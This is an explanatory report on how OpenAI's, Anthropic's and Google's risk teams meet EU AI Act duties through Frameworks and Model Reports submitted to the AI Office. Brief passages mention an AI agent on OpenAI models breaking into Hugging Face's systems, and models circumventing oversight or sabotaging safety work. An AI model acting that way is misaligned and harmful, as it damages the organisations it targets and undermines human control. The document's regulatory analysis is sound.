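# How frontier AI developers' risk teams deal with the EU AI Office

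## The AI Office, the developers it supervises and their risk teams

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies offering general-purpose AI models in the European Union. It works under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. A few of those companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have extra safety and security duties under the Act because their models are so capable. These companies have frontier-risk teams, which work out whether a new model could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day.

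Frontier AI developers' risk teams predate the developers' duties under the EU rules. OpenAI announced one in 2023, almost two years before the rules began to apply. For the first year of those rules, the AI Office could ask developers questions but could not force them to answer. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines.

### Which models and which companies

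The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu beside *Article 51*, covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before launch.

Breadth is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses a rule of thumb. According to its *General FAQ* on the rules, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the total roughly measures the computing used in training. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small by current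 standards, typically takes about 10^23 operations. The Commission allows exceptions for narrow models above the threshold and versatile ones below it.

The extra duties start at a much higher threshold and concern systemic risk. The Act, as quoted beside *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the strongest models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. A general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University,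 placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above that threshold.

A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument, and end if the Commission accepts it. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

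Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve and developers get more out of each operation. The Act therefore requires the Commission to change the threshold when the state of the art calls for it. The European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as under review.

All these duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. They apply wherever the company is based and however it supplies the model, whether as a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the model). They also apply to internal use if the company depends on the model for processes essential to a product or service it sells. A firm that adapts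 somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Most businesses that customise a model use far less.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly and free of charge, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model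 poses systemic risk. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page also obliges all providers to cooperate with the Commission "as necessary", which arguably gives even an informal question from the AI Office some legal weight.

Article 55, which Eduverse reproduces in *General-purpose AI models*, adds safety duties for systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing, selling and using the model. They must protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it against attack. They must also keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.

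That is nearly all of Article 55's first paragraph, and it leaves a risk team to guess how many tests are enough, how much risk is acceptable, and who decides. In 2025, CSET also called the Act relatively vague on how providers should carry out these requirements.

### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, civil society and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to the few companies with systemic-risk models.

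The third chapter matters most to a frontier-risk team. It requires the company to assess four risks every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks. It chooses how much risk it will accept, but must set that level in advance so that it cannot quietly raise it when a launch is close. It explains its methods and conclusions to the AI Office in two documents, a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report.

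Signatories can show compliance more easily by pointing to the Code. According to a second European Commission *General FAQ*, this one on the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. The AI Office also undertook that for the first year, up to 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that did not implement every commitment immediately as acting in good faith, and would help them implement the rest.

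Regulators do not have to assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. CSET wrote in 2025 that the Code offers such a "presumption of conformity", but the Act reserves it for companies that meet European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, says in its recitals that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant this presumption. The Code's own text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

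A company that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties as a signatory but a less certain way of proving that it meets them. Articles 53 and 55 require it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice, it has to defend its method as well as its results. A company that signs only one chapter of the code must still demonstrate compliance by its own means in the areas the other chapters cover.

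The list of signatories has shrunk a little. Kroet (2025) reported some 26 companies on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and one partial signatory. Many of the other full signatories, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, are smaller firms that probably have little use for the safety chapter. The partial signatory, xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and, as TechInformed reported, criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach".

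Meta refused to sign the Code at all, calling it too restrictive. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had still not signed a year later, and it is not on the September list. The first list had no Chinese companies, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are absent from the later one. Even so, the European Commission says in its note *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers are signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three developers whose risk teams have the longest public record, use the Code as their working rulebook.

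### When the duties apply

The Act began to apply in stages. The AI Office spent a year supervising without powers of compulsion because of the gap between the first two dates below.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

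The last row applies to all four models that CSET named in 2025. They came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. A company can therefore have one model under full enforcement and an older one still in its transition period.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, caused some confusion because it delayed a large part of the Act but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. It moved the main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still has the duties for general-purpose models starting on 2 August 2025, the fines starting a year later and an August 2027 deadline for older models. Lawyers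 at Wilson Sonsini also concluded in WSGR Data Advisor (2026) that the Omnibus does not affect the start of enforcement.

### What frontier-risk teams did before the EU duties

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 and published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The team tested models in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It graded the risk in each area from low to critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if none was critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations to the company's leadership, which made the final decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework, keeping only the top two grades and removing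 persuasion from the risks it tracked.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. It works like a laboratory's biosafety levels. As models become more dangerous, the company must move to a higher "AI Safety Level", with tighter security and stricter limits on use. The Responsible Scaling team maintains the policy, and a Responsible Scaling Officer is accountable for carrying it out. Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone trying to build a weapon, though it had not established that the model needed this level.

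Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The company defined "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm without added protections, and designed tests to give warning before a model reached them. It aimed to repeat the tests each time the effective computing power behind a model grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model).

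The job was much the same at all three companies. Each team looked for dangerous capabilities, compared its findings with a threshold from the company's own document, and passed the result to senior people who could hold back a release. Outsiders mostly saw this work through the system card, the public document that a developer issues with a model, and no regulator in the EU had a right to see the rest.

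The company could also change the rules. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it presented this as a strength, noting that it had refined its policy several times in nearly two years, most recently to clarify which attackers its third-level security has to cover. That is a fair point in a young field where nobody is sure which tests work, but it also means that the people bound by the policy were editing it themselves.

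Across the industry, developers did less than these three frameworks suggest. CSET, summarizing assessments from that summer, reported that almost no developer had defined how much risk was acceptable. One of those assessments found that fewer than half of the firms it reviewed did substantive testing for capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did test for these capabilities, so the EU duties applied to work they were already doing.

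This makes the effect of the duties hard to see. Anthropic described the Code's Safety and Security Frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and a team that tests whether models can help with bioweapons in 2026 may be doing the same work it did in 2024. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work aligns with the Code, but a company can align by doing new work or by relabelling old work. Incidents can also prompt the same kinds of changes as the law. That same month, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI platform, which would have given OpenAI reason to tighten its controls even without EU regulation.

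Still, the teams' position has changed. They used to have to convince their own management, and now they must also answer to a regulator that can ask for evidence and fine the company over its reply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with who inside a company must own, monitor and check systemic risk, which developers used to decide for themselves. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices after recent incidents.

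## The Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report

A company that has signed the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office two main documents without being asked. The Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company assesses and limits systemic risks across all its models. The Model Report describes how the company applied the framework to one model and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable.

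The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the rules for the Framework in Commitment 1 and for the Model Report in Commitment 7, each divided into numbered measures. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, isn't specifically required to produce either document. It should instead send the AI Office a report on how it intends to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

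### What goes into the Framework

Under Measure 1.1, the Framework describes in outline the processes that the company uses or plans to use. Its most important part is a set of risk tiers, each marking a level of capability at which a particular risk becomes more serious. The company must define the tiers by measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise the company would have no threshold to warn it that the risk was increasing further. Where tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, except for the four risks that it must always assess.

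METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a tier might look like. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, based the draft on the Code and wrote it for an imaginary developer. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing its parameters. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of anyone who wants the advanced hacking capabilities, watch for criminal use and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The Code does not prescribe this threshold or these safeguards. In an update that November, METR (2025) wrote that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

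The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable, individually and together, and justify the result. Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin to allow for capability gains after testing, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. For example, a company using METR's eight-hour line might apply the safeguards once its model can solve six-hour challenges. If the risks are unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the company from going ahead with development, release or use until it has added protections and repeated the assessment.

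Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a developer wants to proceed because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that these clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and required appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 contain no exception for competitors' actions, so the AI Office appears to be tolerating a practice the Code does not provide for.

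In the Framework, the company also forecasts, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other developers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Because the wording is "have a model", the forecast also covers models the company never releases. The forecast is sensitive because a regulator can learn from it how fast the company expects to progress.

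The company must also state whether outsiders, including governments, have any input into its decisions to develop, release or use a model, and if so, by what process. This is only a duty to disclose, so a company that consults nobody can write that.

The remaining entries are mostly procedural. The company lists the points that trigger its lighter tests, such as each time training has used a set amount of computing. These tests are quick, often automated checks between full assessments. The company also describes how it updates the document and who is responsible for each part of the risk work. The European Commission published separate guidance on these responsibilities in October 2026.

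Measure 1.3 requires the company to reassess the Framework every 12 months from a model's launch, or sooner if there is reason to think that it no longer works. A serious incident or a large drop in a safeguard's effectiveness could be such a reason. The reassessment covers whether the processes suit the company's models, including those it expects over the next year, and whether the company followed them. It must record every departure from the Framework and the reason for it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. Developers can still rewrite their own rules, as they did before the EU duties, but they must now explain the changes to the AI Office.

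The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework, or of an update, within five business days of "confirming" it (Measure 1.4). Confirming means obtaining whatever approvals the company's own procedures require, so the five days start when those approvals are complete, even if staff finished the text weeks earlier.

### What goes into the Model Report

Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, training, capabilities and behavioural tendencies at a high level. It also explains how the model differs from the company's other models and which versions will be on the market. It supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), the principles it wants the model to follow and the topics on which the model should refuse. The company also has to report how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate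 other models.

The central argument is the company's detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, which Measure 7.2 ("Reasons for proceeding") requires. The company also lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, if the justification depends on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, one condition would be that somebody finds a reliable way round it. The company also explains how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

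Measure 7.3, which probably accounts for most of the risk team's work, requires the company to submit all evaluation results that bear on the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the company must explain the tasks, the scoring, how testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples can show the AI Office why a model got a particular score. A model that scores 40% on a hacking test may be weak, but it may also have refused half the tasks or struggled with a broken tool. Five samples is a small number, but random selection stops the company from choosing the most favourable ones.

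Under the same measure, the company compares the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers elicit its full capabilities. It describes each safeguard and its limitations, and states which attackers the company's security should withstand. For the next six months, it also outlines how it intends to develop the model further, how more advanced models may differ, and which new protections it plans.

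Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explains why it chose those evaluators. A company that used no independent evaluators must justify that. It can show that the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or that it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days.

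Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that matter beyond the model being reported on, such as a much more efficient architecture or signs that the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Either could affect the wider system of supervision. For example, an efficient enough architecture could let a model trained below the 10^25 threshold match one trained above it.

Despite this detail, companies still choose their own methods. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, concludes that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, which makes the results hard to compare, and five transcripts from each company do not help much if the companies ran different tests.

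Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, goes further, arguing that safety work involves decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels providers to disclose these as decisions. That seems too strong for signatories. Under Measure 7.2, they must justify their view of acceptable risk and describe how they decided to proceed, and under Measure 7.3, they must state their methods and many of their assumptions. Measure 10.1 also requires them to record key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and to provide these on request. The criticism is fairer about when to stop testing. Nothing in Commitment 7 specifically requires a company to explain why it stopped when it did, or which tests it considered and dropped, so the AI Office would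 have to think to ask.

### Updating and delivering the report

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples in Measure 7.6 include a condition listed in the report coming true, the model gaining new tools or further training, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Similar models include those of other developers, so a company may have to revise its report after another company's accident. An update may also be needed if better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong.

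The company normally has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. But if it is deliberately changing a model that is on the market, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change.

For its most capable models on the market, the company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (what its tools and surroundings let it do) have not changed since the last report, if it will launch a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk identified.

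Under Measure 7.7, the company must submit the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It must submit updates within five business days of confirming them. It may redact the report only where national security laws require it to. Measure 1.4 does not make this exception for the Framework. The company submits both documents through EU SEND, the platform the European Commission requires.

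A company can deliver a report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim report with the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The AI Office therefore gets the argument for release on time, but may not get the test results behind it until three weeks later, when the model is already on the market.

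### Lighter rules for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code lets companies avoid repeating some work on models that add no material risk. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that came on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, or one that has since passed a full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The company must have no other reason to doubt that the reference model's risks are acceptable. It must also know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards, so a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify.

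The new model must then pass three tests. First, the company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, although the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would make the new model materially riskier. A new flagship model will almost always fail the second test because the company built it to score higher, so the category better suits smaller and cheaper versions.

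A model that qualifies for a given risk needs no independent external evaluation for that risk. The company can skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk, and does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. It still has to write the report and send it to the AI Office, with an explanation of why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

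### The calendar for an invented model

Suppose a company notifies the Commission of a new systemic-risk model on 10 January 2027 and plans to launch it on 1 March. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets a two-week limit for notification, so the company is late if the model reached the threshold, or the company knew that it would, before 27 December.

The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before launch. These limits fall on 7 and 15 February, so the deadline is the earlier date, 7 February. If the company moved the launch forward to 15 February, the deadline would become 1 February, two weeks before launch. An established developer will already have a Framework, and can probably meet the deadline by checking that it covers the new model.

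| Date | What is due | What the risk team must have finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January 2027 | Notification to the Commission | Evidence that the model meets or will meet the threshold, usually a calculation of training compute |
| 7 February | Confirmed Framework | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria, protections for each tier, forecasts for higher tiers and trigger points for lighter tests |
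| 12 February | Unredacted Framework at the AI Office, if confirmed on the last working day before 7 February | No new evidence |
| 1 March | Launch and Model Report | Evaluations, risk estimates, tests of safeguards, the decision that the risks are acceptable, and the full write-up |
| 22 March | Full Model Report, if the company can use the 15-day delay | The write-up of methods, results, samples and protections (the interim report was due at launch) |
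| 1 September | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | A new assessment, reusing earlier parts that still hold, and a changelog |
| 1 March 2028 | Framework reassessment | A review of whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company followed it |

Delaying the full report to 22 March helps the people writing it more than those running the tests, because Measure 1.2 still requires a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. If the report arrives on 22 March, it is unclear whether the six-month deadline for the update runs from that date or from launch, so 1 September is the safer date.

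Testing has to start well before the later deadlines. According to Appendix 3, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. To finish by 1 March, testing has to begin by 1 February, ignoring public holidays. If the company first holds a 20-day public call for outside evaluators, the call has to open by 4 January, six days before it notifies the Commission. This schedule leaves no time to fix a safeguard that fails. Having evaluators already under contract lets a company start later.

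### Who can read which document

Developers, researchers and journalists use "framework" and "report" for several different documents, only some of which are public.

| Document | What it covers | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and Security Framework | The company's method for all its models | The AI Office, in full |
| Model Report | One model, or several closely linked ones | The AI Office, with cuts only for national security laws |
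| Published summary | A shortened Framework or Model Report | The public |
| System card | One model, with contents the developer chooses | The public |

Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but a Model Report summary must still describe, at a high level, the risk assessment results and the protections. A system card, whose format the developer chooses, can contain much of the same information. A company could presumably use it as the summary, but would still have to send the Model Report to the AI Office.

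System cards often contain less about methods than Measure 7.3 requires. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found that these public documents, which it confusingly calls "model reports", frequently omit basic details of how developers ran their tests. Under its proposed standard, developers would report details such as the number of test questions, the exact model version and the results that would disprove their conclusion. A signatory has to give the AI Office much of this, including the conditions under which its case for release would fail.

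Some details, such as test questions about weapons, are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show these details to an independent body and include its statement in the public document. The AI Office sees such details, but the safety chapter does not provide for a public statement from it, so readers of a system card cannot tell whether the AI Office found the fuller version convincing. The public should at least be able to check which models have the extra duties, since Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of systemic-risk models.

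Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers the unpublished material. The Commission must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as public and national security interests. It may request only the data it strictly needs, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once it no longer needs them. EU law makes exceptions to the protection of trade secrets, for instance for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, if they have agreed to keep it adequately confidential.

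The Act generally handles documentation in a similar way. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how, under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, companies share sensitive information confidentially with narrower audiences. This gives companies a reason to be candid with the AI Office, but outsiders have to take the quality of the reports on trust.

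### OpenAI's reporting rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released on 28 May, explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements. It is the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework under the Code, and it also serves as the framework that California requires under its Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It describes the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

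The summary sets out risk tiers, though not for every category. It gives no estimate of when OpenAI expects to reach the higher tiers. This omission does not show a breach, because Measure 10.2 lets companies leave out commercially sensitive material. If OpenAI is following Measure 1.1, the estimates are in the version it gave the AI Office.

In section 4, OpenAI commits to documenting the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report and publishing details in system cards or other reports at launch. It will reassess the risks and update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting them. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. These are similar to the examples in Measure 7.6, though OpenAI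 leaves out near misses and improved test methods.

The six-monthly rule is looser than the Code's. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the reports on its most capable models once every six months, whereas signatories have to provide an update unless an exception applies. OpenAI then gives three conditions under which it will not consider an update necessary:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update. The Code's exception has no "materially", and also requires that the model's tendencies and affordances have not changed.
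- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Under the Code, the company "will" do so, which arguably demands more certainty.
- The model is similarly safe or safer under Appendix 2.2 of the Code. This matches the Code, which adds that the model must qualify for every risk identified.

The first difference could matter if OpenAI gives a model access to new tools but its underlying capabilities stay the same. Under the Code, this exception would no longer excuse OpenAI from the six-monthly update, because the model's affordances have changed, but under OpenAI's wording it could still apply. OpenAI might update the report anyway, because its other grounds for an update include a new integration that materially increases risk. The unpublished Framework may also follow the Code more closely. Still, the AI Office would have good reason to ask about the difference.

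OpenAI also promises the public a changelog within 30 days of a material update to the Frontier Governance Framework. The AI Office is entitled to any update of the full Framework within five business days of confirmation.

### A checkpoint updated after launch

Developers often replace a model with a new checkpoint, a saved version with slightly different parameters, without changing the product's name. Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, so a new checkpoint does not necessarily need its own Model Report, though it may require an update to the existing one.

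Suppose the invented company releases a new checkpoint on 1 June, and extra training on programming has made the model much better at hacking. Its capabilities have changed materially, so the company must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before release. It must then send the update within five business days of confirming it, unless it qualifies for the 15-day delay.

If the checkpoint only makes the model's tone friendlier, and scores and safeguards stay the same, the company can release it without updating the report. A small gain in ability may be too minor to require an update in June, but in September the company can no longer write that the model's capabilities "have not changed". It would then have to update the report or rely on another exception, probably by arguing that the checkpoint is similarly safe. With OpenAI's qualifier "materially", the small gain would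 not require an update in either month.

Comparisons between checkpoints could also let risk build up. The company may disregard minor gains over the reference model, and Appendix 2 leaves unclear whether a checkpoint that passed a reduced assessment can serve as the next reference. If it can, small gains could add up to a large one without any checkpoint failing its comparison. The company must allow for uncertainty in each comparison, which reduces the problem, but a careful risk team would keep comparing new checkpoints with the last version that went through every test.

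### A model used only inside the company

The Code sets duties for the development and use of models, and its definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. A company therefore has to take internal models into account in its Framework, and under Measure 4.2 it should not keep using one whose risks it finds unacceptable. But the Model Report is due only when the company places a model on the market.

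Internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if the company depends on the model for a process essential to something it sells. The invented company therefore does not need a Model Report for a model it runs only in research experiments. It is less clear whether the company needs one for a model that writes much of its code. That probably depends on whether it could still deliver its products without the model.

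OpenAI's public text is narrower on this point. Its risk process applies to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", and then only for risks that come from circumventing oversight. Under the Code, a company assesses all the systemic risks of an internal model within the Code's scope. METR's example would go beyond the Code, because its imaginary developer publicly announces when a model becomes capable of sabotaging the company's safety work, whether or not it has released the model.

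The AI Office depends mostly on indirect information about a model that stays in the research lab. The Framework's forecasts should show when the company expects to have a model in a higher tier. Reports on the company's released models should describe, in general terms, how more advanced models may differ and which other AI models will help to develop the released ones over the next six months.

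## Supervisory dialogue between the AI Office and developers

A developer's Framework and Model Report leave the AI Office with many questions. During the first year of the EU duties, the Office could ask them only informally, and developers decided how much to answer.

Supervisory dialogue is the continuing exchange between the Office and a provider outside formal demands and proceedings. It can include meetings, calls, follow-up questions about a document, early warnings of bad news and offers to let officials try a model. The Office now has stronger powers, but a Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

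### Lobbying, structured dialogue and formal requests

Supervisory dialogue is about how one company meets existing rules, while lobbying tries to change the rules or persuade officials to apply them less strictly. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a company that tells the Office why a test is impractical is both answering a question and arguing for a less strict reading of the Code.

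A formal request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A company that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. When the AI Office asks a question informally, the company has only a general duty to cooperate.

The Act also provides for a narrower "structured dialogue" that comes just before a formal step. Under Article 91, the AI Office "may initiate a structured dialogue" before it sends a request for information (ai-act-law.eu). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes two further versions. Under Article 92, the Office can hold one before it asks for access to a model, to find out about the company's own tests and safeguards. Under Article 93, it can hold one before it requires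 a company to take corrective measures.

The word "may" means the Office can skip the conversation and go straight to the formal step. Dialogue under Article 93 can have the most serious result. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can "make those commitments binding" and declare that it has no further grounds for action (*Article 93, EU AI Act*). Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

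| Exchange | Subject | If the company declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying | What the rules should be | It loses a chance to persuade |
| Supervisory dialogue | How the company meets the existing rules | No direct penalty, but the Office may follow up formally |
| Structured dialogue | A formal step that the Office is considering | The Office can take the step anyway |
| Request for information | Documents or answers that the request specifies | The Commission can fine it |

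Articles 91 to 93 began to apply on 2 August 2026, so any earlier discussions between the Office and the developers were not structured dialogue in the legal sense and could not lead to binding commitments under Article 93.

### The cooperative first year

The Commission described the AI Office's approach to supervision in its July 2025 guidelines for providers. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the Office would take a "collaborative, staged and proportionate approach", and providers should contact it themselves if they wanted that treatment.

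According to Christoph, the guidelines state that signatories of the Code will receive more trust, while other providers should expect to receive more requests for information and to supply more detail. The European Commission invited companies to write to the AI Office with questions about the signing process.

Signatories could also join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce* reports that most did. The taskforce must meet at least once a year. Its members discuss how to apply the Code, share research relevant to compliance and hear what the Office expects. They may also comment on draft guidance, which is somewhat like lobbying, although the Office must still hold normal public consultations.

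The taskforce met more often than required and held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE reports that the AI Office used this meeting to present ways for developers to study how a model is used after release. Data on this use can show how the model behaves in real applications, which tests before release may miss, and can inform the developer's assessment of systemic risk. At the meeting, the Office also gave its view of marginal-risk clauses and went through a copyright measure that requires signatories to help rights holders learn about the web crawlers that collect training data.

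This guidance is useful, but the members are competitors, and a company is unlikely to describe the weaknesses of an unreleased model in front of the others. The more sensitive conversations therefore have to be one-to-one, and very little about them is public.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative". Providers had time to work out whether the rules covered them, prepare their documents and decide whether to sign the Code. This is one firm's experience, and because the firm sells compliance services, it has some interest in telling companies that the easy period is over. But the account fits the Act's timetable. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet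 Yicai, likewise describes the year without enforcement powers as a period of adjustment.

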